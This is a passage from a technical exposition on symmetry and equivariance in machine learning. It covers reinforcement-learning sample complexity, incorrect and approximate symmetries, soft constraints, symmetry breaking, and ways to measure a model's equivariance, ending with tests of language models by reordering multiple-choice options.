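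Researchers studied symmetry in such problems well before neural networks used it. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of each next state. An *MDP homomorphism* maps an MDP to a smaller one by merging equivalent state-action pairs, preserving the rewards and the probabilities of moving between merged states. An optimal policy for the smaller process then gives an optimal policy for the original. In 2020, van der Pol and colleagues built this idea into *MDP homomorphic networks*, whose layers satisfy the equivariance condition for the states and actions.

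Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, derived bounds on how much experience such symmetries save. They count the episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best expected reward by more than ε. A standard upper bound, apart from logarithmic factors and the chosen level of confidence, is proportional to

H²C|S||A|/ε²,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and C is the largest number of possible next states. For a ring of positions with |G| rotations, merging equivalent states divides this bound by |G|.

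In their general theorem, the reduction is larger because the numbers of states and actions are divided separately by the sizes of their orbits. For a mirror symmetry, this would reduce the number of state–action pairs by a factor of up to four. But a group G can merge at most |G| pairs into one, which limits the reduction for a mirror symmetry to a factor of two, so the result for the ring is safer to rely on.

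In the simplest experiment, an agent moves one or two steps in either direction around a ring of N cells, looking for a goal and avoiding mines. Rotating the ring doesn't change what "one step clockwise" means, so φ leaves the actions unchanged and the best policy is invariant. The symmetric version of the method rotates each ring so that the goal is always in the same position.

| Cells in the ring | Steps to converge without symmetry | Steps with symmetry | Ratio |
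|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

The advantage grows with the size of the ring but doesn't match the factor of N in the bound. It is much smaller than N up to 35 cells, then jumps to twice N at 40 cells, where the ordinary method appears to break down. The bounds limit only the worst case, so they don't predict the ratio in a particular experiment.

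On the Rubik's cube, φ does act on the actions. Turning the whole cube can bring its top face to the front, so a twist of the top face becomes a twist of the front face. The cube has 24 such rotations. Mazouz and colleagues used them in two ways, canonicalisation and an MDP homomorphic network, and compared both with an ordinary network. Canonicalisation replaces each scrambled cube with a standard choice among its 24 rotated copies.

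| Cube size | Ordinary network | Canonicalisation | MDP homomorphic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2×2 | 100% solved | 100% | 100% |
| 3×3×3 | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 4×4×4 | 61.7% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 5×5×5 | 42.7% | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Using symmetry made almost no difference on the two smaller cubes, where the ordinary network already solved nearly everything. It raised the success rate on the two larger cubes by 33 to 41 percentage points. Canonicalisation did slightly better than the equivariant network. It needs no special layers, because its network only has to estimate the value of a position, which is the same for all 24 rotated copies of that position.

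## When the assumed symmetry is wrong, partial or broken

The rotational symmetry of the Rubik's cube is exact, but other tasks fit their assumed symmetry only roughly. Suppose a network uses camera pictures to choose a car's steering angle, with positive angles to the right. Its designer may assume that mirroring the picture reverses the sign of the angle. But this car pulls to the left, so it needs an angle of 2° to go straight. A left bend that would otherwise need −12° therefore needs −10°. Its mirror image needs 14°, but the assumed rule gives 10°.

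### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways an assumed symmetry can relate to a task. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) applies the distinction to individual inputs. For a real input x, a transformation g and the true function f, the assumed equivariance is *correct* at x if g·x can also occur as an input and f(g·x) = φ(g)f(x). It is *incorrect* if g·x can occur but f(g·x) ≠ φ(g)f(x). It is *extrinsic* if g·x never occurs.

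The mirror rule is incorrect for the car that pulls to the left, though it would be correct without the pull. If the car only laps an oval track counterclockwise, the rule is extrinsic for the bends, because every bend goes left and mirroring one produces a right bend, which no real picture shows.

A single group can produce all three cases. In a set of upright handwritten digits, tilting a 4 by a few degrees gives another ordinary 4, so invariance is correct. Turning a 6 upside down gives a 9, so invariance is incorrect. An upside-down 4 doesn't look like any digit in the set, so invariance is extrinsic. Whether invariance is incorrect or extrinsic can be a matter of judgement. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, treat 6 and 9 as different digits that only look similar, since networks can classify upright ones accurately. On that view, an upside-down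 6 isn't a real 9 and never occurs in the data.

### The least possible error under an incorrect symmetry

Incorrect equivariance causes errors that more data cannot remove. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* derives lower bounds on these errors one orbit at a time. An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the most common correct label. Its error rate on the orbit is therefore at least the share of inputs whose correct label is different.

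When an invariant model returns a number, the value that minimizes squared error is the average of the correct outputs for all transformed versions of an input, weighted by how often each version occurs. The unavoidable error is the variance of those outputs. An equivariant model has a similar bound if φ preserves lengths, but we first undo the transformation by replacing each correct output f(g·x) with φ(g)⁻¹f(g·x), then take the variance. If the assumed symmetry were correct, these values would all be equal and the variance would be zero.

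Suppose the steering network sees the left bend in three quarters of its bend pictures and the right bend in the other quarter.

| Assumed effect of mirroring | Values that must agree | Best compromise | Least squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 and 14 | −4 | 108 |
| Reverses the sign | −10 and −14 | −11 | 3 |

Invariance and the sign rule are both wrong here, but assuming invariance gives an error 36 times as large. On a straight road that looks the same in a mirror, the sign rule gives the larger error. It forces the output to be 0, for a squared error of 4, while an invariant model can return the correct value of 2.

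The error also depends on how detailed the output is. If the network only had to label each bend "left" or "right", swapping the labels when the input is mirrored would be exactly correct, and the car's pull would not matter. An invariant classifier would still be wrong on at least a quarter of the bends.

Wang and colleagues tested such a limit with pictures of three coloured ducks. A network received two pictures, the second with every duck turned by the same multiple of 45 degrees, and had to predict the angle. Turning both pictures together doesn't change the answer, so invariance is correct. They then made invariance incorrect by reversing the sign of the angle whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one in the first picture, because turning both pictures can change which duck is on the left.

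Reversing the sign has no effect on angles of 0 and 180 degrees, which make up a quarter of the labels. For the other six angles, half of each orbit has the reversed label, so an invariant network can be right at most half the time. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½ = 62.5%. The equivariant network's measured accuracy matched this limit, and an ordinary convolutional network did better.

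### Transformed inputs that never occur

These lower bounds don't apply to extrinsic equivariance, where no transformation turns one real input into another. An equivariant function can then take any value on each real input, unless the input is itself symmetric, which restricts the output. The constraint otherwise affects only the model's outputs on inputs that don't occur in the data, but it can still change what the model learns from limited data.

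In the duck experiment, Wang and colleagues also altered the pictures in ways that made invariance extrinsic, such as viewing the ducks from an oblique angle. Turning such a picture also tilts the ground, which no real picture shows, so it isn't the same as turning the ducks. The equivariant network was still more accurate than the convolutional network under every such alteration, especially with few training examples. Training the convolutional network on turned pictures made it almost as accurate. Although unrealistic, the turned pictures apparently helped the networks learn how the ducks themselves turn.

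*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* shows that the same kind of constraint can do harm. Consider a linear classifier of points in space that must be invariant to reversing the height. The only way for it to satisfy this is to ignore height altogether. Take four points with these positions and labels:

| Horizontal position | Height | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | A |
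| (1, 1) | 1 | A |
| (0, 1) | 2 | B |
| (1, 0) | 2 | B |

Every height is positive, so reversing its sign never produces another point in the data. A classifier that uses height can separate the labels with a threshold of 1.5. Without height, the points are the corners of a square with the same label at opposite corners, and a straight line can classify at most three of them correctly. This problem affects two of the 16 ways to label the four points. The harm comes from combining invariance with a linear model. A more flexible invariant model could use the absolute value of the height and classify all four points correctly.

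An extrinsic constraint can also remove useful information about pose. Photographs usually show coffee mugs upright, whereas baseballs appear in any orientation. Lawrence and colleagues measure this bias by training a small network to distinguish original examples from randomly transformed ones. If all poses are equally likely, the network's accuracy can't reliably exceed 50%. If every original is upright and the group consists of four rotations, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because half the examples are transformed and a quarter of those remain upright.

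One study found that some orientations are much more common than others in standard data sets of molecules, catalysts and 3D objects. Equivariant methods still helped on some of these data sets, but not on others, particularly where orientation helped predict the labels. The study also cites an earlier finding that rotation equivariance improves results on MNIST digits only when the digits have been artificially rotated.

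Averaging over the group can raise a model's error when poses are uneven, as it did for the inputs −1 and 1 earlier. The increase can be large if inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose the label is an input u plus noise, and the group reverses the sign of a second input v, which has no effect on the label. Both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Least squares can estimate the sum of the two weights accurately, but it can't easily determine how to divide it between u and v. The errors in the two weights mostly cancel because u and v are nearly equal.

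Averaging the fitted model over the group sets the weight of v to zero, so it no longer offsets the error in the weight of u. With 100 examples and unit noise, the expected excess error rises from 0.021 to 0.52. A model fitted to u alone has an expected excess error of 0.010. Lawrence and colleagues prove that in least squares with enough examples, averaging a fitted model can increase its error without limit, whereas training on all transformed copies always helps. If there are more inputs than examples, training on transformed copies can also hurt, because an input such as v can then make up for missing information about u, and augmentation makes v useless.

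### How long an approximate symmetry pays off

An incorrect symmetry can still be worth assuming if it's nearly correct and data are scarce. The *symmetry defect* ε is the distance between the true function and the nearest function that has the assumed symmetry. The error from noise falls as the number of examples grows, but the error from the defect stays at ε².

Consider linear maps from d numbers on a circle to d numbers on the same circle, with cyclic shifts as the assumed symmetry. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and each output has noise of variance σ². The true matrix is a circulant matrix plus a defect whose squared entries add up to ε², chosen so that the circulant matrix is the nearest one to the true matrix. An unconstrained model has d² free weights, and a circulant one has d. As in exact least squares, each free weight adds about σ²/n to the expected error, so

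error without the constraint ≈ σ²d²/n,

error with the constraint ≈ ε² + σ²d/n.

The constraint adds ε² and saves σ²d(d − 1)/n. These are equal when the number of examples is

n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε².

The equivariant model has lower error than the unconstrained model below n* and higher error above it. Halving the defect quadruples n*.

*The Symmetry Budget* (Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured this crossover with d = 12 and σ = 0.5. It scaled the circulant part to make its squared entries sum to 1, so a defect of 0.4 has 16% of the circulant part's squared size.

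| Symmetry defect ε | Predicted n* | Measured crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13,200 | 13,849 |
| 0.1 | 3,300 | 3,357 |
| 0.2 | 825 | 926 |
| 0.4 | 206 | 224 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 70 |

The prediction is least accurate in the last row because it divides the unconstrained error by n, while the exact formula for least squares divides it by n − d − 1 (here n − 13). With that correction, the predicted crossover is about 220 for ε = 0.4 and about 65 for ε = 0.8. The measured values also tend to be slightly high because the tested sample sizes were about 14% apart, and each value is the first size at which the unconstrained model had the lower error.

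A small nonlinear experiment showed a similar crossover. With a defect of 0.4 and 800 examples, an equivariant two-layer network had a test error of 0.024, compared with 0.032 for an unconstrained one. At 3,200 examples, the equivariant network's error was still 0.023, while the unconstrained network's had fallen to 0.011. With a defect of 0.1, the equivariant network had the lower error at every sample size tested. The true function in this experiment was itself a two-layer network of the same form, so the result may not carry over to practical tasks.

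### Assuming only part of a symmetry

Assuming a smaller group is a compromise between full shift symmetry and no constraint. For twelve positions, shifts by multiples of three places form a group of four elements and leave 36 free weights, compared with 12 for all shifts and 144 for no constraint. This compromise doesn't help if the defect points in a random direction among the matrices orthogonal to the circulant ones.

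A constraint that leaves p free weights then excludes, on average, a fraction (d² − p)/(d² − d) of the squared defect. The total error is about

ε²(d² − p)/(d² − d) + σ²p/n.

For a fixed number of examples, this is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at one end, with either all the symmetry or none. Mohammad and colleagues compared six groups across 60 combinations of defect and sample size, and the best choice was always one of these two extremes.

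A smaller group can be best if the true function nearly has that group's symmetry. In another experiment, the defect had a large part that was equivariant to shifts by three places, with squared size 0.1225, and a small part that wasn't, with squared size 0.0064. With n examples, the error is about 0.1289 + 3/n with all shifts, 0.0064 + 9/n with shifts by three places, and 36/n with no constraint. The best choice should therefore change at about 49 examples and again at about 4,200. In the measurements, the full symmetry was best up to about 50 examples, shifts by three places from 80 to 2,500, and no constraint from 5,000.

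### Soft constraints

Another compromise is a *soft constraint*, which allows a model to break the symmetry but penalises it for doing so. In the linear example, training can minimise the squared error summed over the examples plus μ times the squared size of the non-equivariant part of the matrix. If n is much larger than d, the penalty multiplies the unconstrained estimate of that part by about n/(n + μ). The model is unconstrained when μ is zero and approaches the equivariant model as μ goes to infinity.

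Shrinking the non-equivariant part by a factor a leaves an error of

(1 − a)²ε² + a²σ²d(d − 1)/n,

where the first term comes from shrinking the true defect and the second from the remaining noise. The best factor is a = n/(n + n*), so the best penalty μ is n* itself. The resulting error is ε²n*/(n + n*), which is lower than the error of either extreme at every sample size. The gain is largest at the crossover, where a = ½ and the soft constraint halves this error. If there are many fewer or many more examples than n*, it does little better than the better of the two extremes.

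Choosing the best penalty requires knowing the size of the defect, but in practice a designer can compare several penalties on held-out examples. Neural networks can also use soft constraints, and Mohammad and colleagues mention two methods. *Residual pathway priors*, by Finzi and colleagues, make equivariance a preference, and a method by Romero and Lohit learns from the data how much equivariance to impose.

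Petrache and Trivedi (2023) derived a more general form of the trade-off that also covers nonlinear models, in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*. They distinguish *partial* equivariance, which holds for only some of the transformations, from *approximate* equivariance, which holds for all of them up to a small error. A digit classifier that is invariant to tilts of up to 30 degrees is partially invariant. These tilts don't form a group, because two tilts of 20 degrees make one of 40, but the theory also covers such sets.

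They describe the amount of symmetry in a class of models by λ, the fraction of the transformations that every model in the class respects to within a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the group is finite and there are enough examples, their upper bound on the total error contains the terms

Aλ^(2/q) + B/√(nλ),

where q measures the dimension of the group, and A and B don't depend on n or λ. Assuming more symmetry raises the first term, which bounds the error from excluding the true function, and lowers the second, which bounds the gap between training and test error. The sum has a single minimum. For q = 1, the best λ is proportional to n^(−1/5), so it halves when the number of examples becomes 32 times as large.

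This formula is of limited use for choosing a model. The number A depends on how quickly the true function can change, but not on whether it has the assumed symmetry. The first term is therefore positive even for a perfectly symmetric task, where the true error from assuming the symmetry is zero. Petrache and Trivedi acknowledge that their best λ isn't precise, and their theory doesn't cover the group of all reorderings.

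### Averaging over the wrong rotations

Any constraint can reduce a model's freedom to fit noise, so part of the benefit of equivariance might come from having a constraint at all. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this by comparing a correct constraint with an incorrect one of the same size. The task was to classify points in a flat ring around the origin. The two labels alternate across 2n equal sectors of the ring, so rotating a point by 360/n degrees doesn't change its label.

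Adly compared three networks with 1,185 weights each. One averaged its output over the n correct rotations, another averaged over n rotations spaced at 0.7 times the correct angle, and the third had no constraint. Adly recorded how many examples each network needed for at least three of five training runs to reach 80% accuracy. For n = 12, the correctly constrained network needed 400 examples and the unconstrained one needed 6,400.

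The misaligned rotations interfere with the pattern the network has to learn. For n = 12, the correct label depends on the sign of cos 12θ, where θ is a point's angle. Averaging this function over twelve rotations in steps of 30 degrees leaves it unchanged. Using steps of 21 degrees instead reduces its amplitude to about a tenth, because the peaks and troughs mostly cancel.

Adly estimated how quickly the ratio of examples needed without the constraint to examples needed with it changes with the group size, n. A rate of 1 means that doubling n doubles this ratio. The estimated rate for the misaligned network was −0.77, meaning that it did increasingly worse than no constraint as n grew, but the 95% interval, from −1.93 to 1.48, includes zero. The difference between the rates for the misaligned and correctly aligned networks was 1.97, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26, which excludes zero.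 The experiment therefore gives good evidence that alignment matters, and weaker evidence that a misaligned constraint is worse than none.

Adly's study doesn't establish how much data the correct constraint saves. The estimated rate was 1.28, but an interval that accounts for variation between training runs goes from −0.63 to 1.72. A repetition with more closely spaced sample sizes gave −0.82, with a wider interval. Adly chose this measure after seeing the data and describes the study as exploratory.

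### When a symmetric input needs a less symmetric output

The network that Smidt and colleagues trained to deform a square into a rectangle failed because an equivariant output must keep every symmetry of its input. Xie and Smidt distinguish two reasons why a task may need to break this rule. In *explicit* symmetry breaking, something outside the input favours one output. For example, an external magnetic field makes the atoms in a piece of iron line up with it. In *spontaneous* symmetry breaking, nothing favours any output, but the system still settles on one. Without an external field, the atoms in each small region of the iron still line up with each other, and all directions are equally likely.

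If the cause of explicit symmetry breaking is known, a designer can supply it as an extra input. A model of iron in a magnetic field can then remain equivariant, because rotating the iron and the field together rotates the result. A model that distinguishes 6 from 9 can also keep its symmetry if it receives an arrow showing which way is up, because turning both the picture and the arrow leaves the label unchanged. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) reports that the proven generalisation gains of equivariant models extend to models with such an extra pose input, as long as they are equivariant to transforming both inputs together.

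If the cause is unknown, researchers can look for it through training. Smidt and colleagues gave every corner of the square the same extra input, initially zero, and alternately adjusted the network's weights and this input to reduce the error. The gradient that adjusts the input must keep the symmetries shared by the network's output and the target rectangle, but it can break others. The network learned to produce the rectangle. The learned input distinguished horizontal from vertical but kept all the rectangle's symmetries. Its simplest component behaved like x² − y², which changes sign under a quarter turn.

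They also applied the method to perovskites, crystals in which groups of atoms form connected octahedra. In the most symmetric form the octahedra are upright, but in many real perovskites they tilt in regular patterns. For one such pattern, the method found an axis of rotation for each octahedron, matching the result of a conventional symmetry analysis.

A learned input of this kind always favours the same output, so it doesn't suit spontaneous symmetry breaking. Soft constraints don't help either. Xie and Smidt point out that if the equivalent outputs are equally common in the training data, the data as a whole are symmetric and don't train a network to break the symmetry, even if it is able to. For the energy curve with lowest points at −1 and 1, such a network would still learn to return their average, 0.

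Random noise can make the choice instead. Adding a little noise to the corners of a square almost always removes its symmetry, and an equivariant network may then return a horizontal or a vertical rectangle. But Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, show that the noise may have to be large. If a network's output never changes by more than k times the change in its input, then

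|φ(g)f(x) − f(x)| ≤ k|g·x − x|.

For the energy curve, reflection must turn an output of 1 into −1, a difference of 2. If k = 10, the noisy input must differ from its own reflection by at least 0.2, and this much noise may make the predictions less accurate.

The inequality also means that nearly symmetric inputs cause difficulties. Exactly symmetric inputs are rare if they are lists of real numbers and the group is finite, but Kaba and Ravanbakhsh give three reasons not to ignore them. Some inputs, such as graphs, are discrete and often have exact symmetries. Physical systems often favour symmetric arrangements. And ReLU can make a hidden layer's features symmetric by setting many of them to zero.

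They propose to replace equivariance with *relaxed equivariance*, which requires only that

f(g·x) = φ(gs)f(x) for some s in the stabiliser of x.

If x has no symmetry, s must be the identity, and this is ordinary equivariance. If x is symmetric, the function may return any one of the equivalent outputs. For the energy curve, it can return 1, because s can be the reflection that cancels g. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh derive a condition for linear layers of this type, but note that solving it may take a lot of computation for large groups. They didn't test the method in experiments.

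A function that returns 1 for the energy curve never returns the equally good answer −1. Xie and Smidt recover every answer by choosing an extra input at random from a *symmetry-breaking set*. For the energy curve, this set can contain 1 and −1, which the reflection swaps. The network is equivariant to reflecting the curve and the extra input together, so if it returns 1 for one choice, it must return −1 for the other. Running it with both choices gives both lowest points, and reflection leaves this pair unchanged.

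For other inputs, the set is harder to choose. To pick out one corner of a triangular prism standing on its base, the extra input might be two arrows, one pointing toward one of the three vertical edges and the other pointing up or down, which gives six choices. Turning the prism by 180 degrees about its vertical axis gives a prism with the same symmetries, so a rule that depends only on the symmetries must use the same set for both. But on the turned prism, the horizontal arrows in that set point to the middles of the sides instead of the edges. Adding the turned arrows makes the set consistent but doubles it to twelve choices. Xie and Smidt show that finding the smallest suitable set is a known problem in group theory, and they list solutions for the symmetry groups of finite objects in space. Their method requires knowing the symmetries of both the input and the desired output in advance.

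## How to measure whether a model is equivariant

A soft constraint leaves a model only partly equivariant, and ordinary training usually does too. To measure how close a model is to being equivariant, we can transform an input, run the model on both versions, and compare f(g·x) with φ(g)f(x). The *equivariance error* is the squared distance between the two, averaged over inputs and transformations. Measuring it requires no labels, because it compares the model's outputs only with each other.

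### A score that a constant can't pass

The raw error depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing every output by 100 divides the squared error by 10,000, although the model is no more equivariant than before. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) corrects for this by dividing the error by the size of the output. For linear layers, *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) divides by the sizes of the weights and the input. But after dividing by the size of the output, adding a large constant to every output lowers the normalized error without making the model more equivariant. In the extreme case, a model that returns the same number for every input is perfectly invariant but useless as a predictor.

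A different denominator closes the loophole. Let X and X′ be two inputs drawn independently, let g be a random element of the group, and write E for the average. The score is

E|f(g·X) − φ(g)f(X)|² / E|f(g·X) − φ(g)f(X′)|².

The score is the equivariance error divided by the same error computed with a different input, X′, in the second term. An equivariant model scores 0 if its predictions vary between inputs. A constant model gives X and X′ the same output, so its numerator and denominator are equal. It scores 1, unless φ leaves the constant unchanged, in which case the score is 0/0 and undefined.

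For example, let f multiply a pair of numbers by the matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (4, 7), and let the group consist of the identity and the swap of the two numbers. The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Swapping before applying f and swapping after give results that differ by the matrix with rows (−2, −6) and (6, 2) times the input. The squared entries of this matrix add up to 80, which is the mean squared difference for the swap. The identity contributes no error, so the average over the group is 40. The mean squared difference between the outputs for two unrelated inputs is 140, so the score is 40/140 ≈ 0.29.

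| Predictor | Equivariance error | Divided by squared output size | Divided by error for unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wx | 40 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Wx/100 | 0.004 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| (5, 5) + Wx/100 | 0.004 | 0.00008 | 0.29 |
| (5, 5) for every input | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Wx averaged over swaps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) instead report the share of a model's squared test error that group averaging would remove. In the earlier example, averaging removed 20 of the total error of 56, so the share is 36%. A designer can use this share to see how much there is to gain, but a model that always gives the same output can still score 0%, because none of its error comes from a lack of equivariance. On molecules, Shen and colleagues found that five to ten random rotations per input gave a stable estimate. With five,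 the uncorrected estimate of the removable error is a fifth too low on average, because the same five rotations are also used to compute the average prediction.

### Small transformations and aliasing

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how quickly equivariance begins to fail as a transformation starts. Write g_t for a transformation by a continuous amount t, such as a rotation by the angle t. The *Lie derivative* of f at x is

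the derivative of φ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t·x) with respect to t, at t = 0.

If f is equivariant, this expression equals f(x) for every t, so its derivative is zero. Gruver and colleagues square the length of the derivative, divide by the number of outputs, and average over inputs.

Suppose f takes an arrow (x, y) and returns (x, 0), and φ rotates the output with the input. Rotating the input by a small angle t changes it to about (x − ty, y + tx), and the prediction becomes about (x − ty, 0). Rotating the prediction back gives about (x − ty, −tx). The derivative with respect to t at t = 0 is (−y, −x), which is zero only for the zero arrow, so equivariance fails everywhere else.

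If the derivative is zero at every input, f is equivariant to large rotations too, because small turns add up to large ones. In practice, researchers average the derivative over a sample of inputs. A small average on upright photographs is weak evidence about how f behaves on upside-down ones. A classifier that gives every image the same label also has a derivative of zero, however inaccurate it is.

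The measure is useful for finding *aliasing*, in which a pattern too fine for the pixel grid appears as a coarser one. Ten pixels in a row can represent waves of up to five cycles. If a nonlinear function squares each value of a four-cycle wave, the result contains an eight-cycle wave, which has the same values at the ten pixels as a two-cycle wave. When the original wave moves half a pixel to the right, the two-cycle pattern moves two pixels to the left.

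Testing with whole-pixel shifts would not reveal this fault. When the original wave moves one pixel to the right, the pattern moves four pixels to the left. Because the pattern repeats every five pixels, this looks the same as the correct shift of one pixel to the right. The earlier argument that ReLU preserves equivariance to shifts also covers only whole pixels. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) found that a common layer that rescales the features at each pixel separately had low error for whole-pixel shifts but high error for translations in general.

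The chain rule splits the Lie derivative of a network into a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the error that the layer introduces, magnified or shrunk by the layers after it. In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to nonlinear functions and to layers that reduce the resolution. In vision transformers, the largest source was the first step, which cuts the image into patches. For one convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for translation, which suggests that aliasing causes all three kinds of error.

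They also compared 410 image classifiers available at the time. More accurate classifiers had lower translation error. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers, although their designers had chosen convolution for its equivariance. A filter designed to prevent aliasing improved equivariance less than a larger model, more data or a better training procedure did. The classifiers were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and even less so on medical images, so measuring on familiar data can overstate a model's equivariance.

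### Hidden layers with an unknown φ

Researchers usually don't know how a hidden layer's features should change when the input does, but they can estimate φ(g) by fitting a map from the features of original images to those of transformed ones. The map must be simple, because equivariance under an arbitrary φ means little. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, required a single linear map, plus a constant, to work for all images. The layer is nearly invariant if the fitted map is close to the identity, and equivariant but not invariant if a different linear map fits well.

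They tested AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012. It misclassified 43% of ordinary photographs and 75% of photographs flipped upside down. They then fed it flipped photographs and used a fitted map to undo the flip in one layer's features before passing them to the remaining layers. They also replaced the map with the identity for some channels, which treats those channels as invariant, and counted how many they could replace without making classification more than 5% worse.

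| Convolutional layer | Error on upside-down photographs, with the map | Channels invariant to upside-down flips | Channels invariant to left-right flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 55% | 54% |
| 2 | 46% | 18% | 51% |
| 3 | 46% | 34% | 62% |
| 4 | 48% | 32% | 89% |
| 5 | 51% | 18% | almost 100% |

The fifth layer is almost completely invariant to left-right flips, which rarely change what a photograph shows. It isn't invariant to upside-down flips, but a linear map can largely undo their effect on its features. How closely a map reproduces the features is an imperfect guide, though, because from the third layer on, the maps that reproduced them most closely gave worse classifications than maps fitted to reduce classification errors.

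*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) gives a layer an equivariance score and an invariance score, both between 0 and 1. It records the layer's features for a batch of images and for transformed copies, then uses canonical correlation analysis to find weighted sums of positions in the feature map that vary together in the two sets. The equivariance score is the average correlation between matched sums. The invariance score multiplies each correlation by the similarity of the two sums' weights, so it is high only if the same positions carry the same information before and after the transformation.

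Lin and colleagues checked the equivariance and invariance scores by transforming a layer's features directly. Both scores were near 1 for unchanged features and near 0 for unrelated random features. The equivariance score stayed above 0.85 under shifts, rotations and changes of scale, while the invariance score dropped sharply. The equivariance score is less strict than the definition of equivariance because it doesn't test whether the maps for different transformations compose correctly.

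They then applied small rotations, shifts and changes of scale to the inputs of ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier. Early layers had an equivariance score of about 0.95 and an invariance score of about 0.11. Equivariance fell with depth and invariance rose, but training on transformed images raised both scores in the deepest layer, equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41.

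Segmentation networks, whose output has to move with the image, showed a different pattern in their second half, which turns compact features back into a full-size mask. Augmentation raised the equivariance score of an early layer in that half from about 0.44 to 0.63, while invariance stayed low. A vision transformer had invariance scores of 0.03 to 0.06 throughout, and equivariance scores of 0.44 to 0.59. The method detects only linear relationships, so a low score can also mean that a layer stores the information in a nonlinear form.

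### Equivariance error and accuracy on new flows

A low equivariance error matters in practice mainly if it goes with accurate predictions. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, tested whether it does on simulated fluid flowing between two walls. The networks took a coarse grid of velocities as input and predicted a grid four times finer in each direction. Rotating a flow rotates its velocities, so the correct function from coarse to fine grids is equivariant, even though the walls give the flow itself preferred directions.

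McConkey and colleagues trained some networks on boxes from the middle of the channel and others on boxes nearer a wall, where the motion depends more strongly on direction. They measured equivariance error over the 24 rotations of a cube, which move grid cells exactly onto other cells and so need no interpolation. They tested accuracy on later moments of the same flow, on a flow with a Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent it is) about five times as high, and on the region of the channel that the network had not been trained on. The table compares an ordinary convolutional network, the same network trained with augmentation, and a network built to be equivariant to the 24 rotations. All errors are in thousandths, with the average flow speed equal to 1.

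| Training region and network | Equivariance error | Later moments | Higher Reynolds number | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, ordinary | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Middle, augmented | 2.0 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Middle, equivariant | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Near wall, ordinary | 17 | 5.7 | 13 | 2.1 |
| Near wall, augmented | 5.5 | 5.7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Near wall, equivariant | 0.051 | 5.5 | 13 | 1.8 |

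Across the convolutional networks, lower equivariance error went with lower prediction error in all three tests. Some of this correlation is a matter of arithmetic. If the true function f* is equivariant and φ preserves lengths, then

|f(g·x) − φ(g)f(x)| ≤ |f(g·x) − f*(g·x)| + |f(x) − f*(x)|.

A model that is accurate on both x and g·x must be nearly equivariant. But a nearly equivariant model may still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake in every orientation.

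The training region also affects both the equivariance error and the prediction error. Networks trained near the wall had higher equivariance errors. They also had higher prediction errors on later moments, partly because the flow there is harder to predict. The same networks did much better in the middle of the channel, which they had never been trained on. Within one region, the link between the two errors is weaker. Near the wall, augmentation cut the equivariance error by two thirds but did not visibly change the prediction error in two of the three tests.

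The exactly equivariant network provides better evidence that equivariance itself helps. It had the lowest error, or tied for it, in every test, with about a seventh of the weights and no augmentation. But its layers also have three times as many features, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate equivariance. McConkey and colleagues write that its advantage over the augmented network grows when the flow changes, but their figures don't clearly show this. For training in the middle, its error was about 6% lower than the augmented network's on later moments and at most 2% lower in the other two tests.

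### Reordering and negating questions for language models

A tester can check a language model in the same way if a change to the question has a known effect on the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question lists Paris, Rome, Madrid and Athens as options A to D, and a model answers B. If the tester reverses the order, Rome becomes option C, so the model should answer C. The letter it chooses should be equivariant to reordering, and the city should be invariant. The tester doesn't need to know which city is correct, but has to leave out options such as "both A and B", whose meaning depends on the order.

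With four options, a model that always answers A passes only in the 6 of 24 possible orders that keep the first option first. Group averaging can reduce this bias. Running the question in four cyclic orders puts each option under each letter once, and averaging each option's probability over the four runs makes the result equivariant to those shifts. But equivariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that always chooses the longest option passes for every order and can still be wrong on every question.

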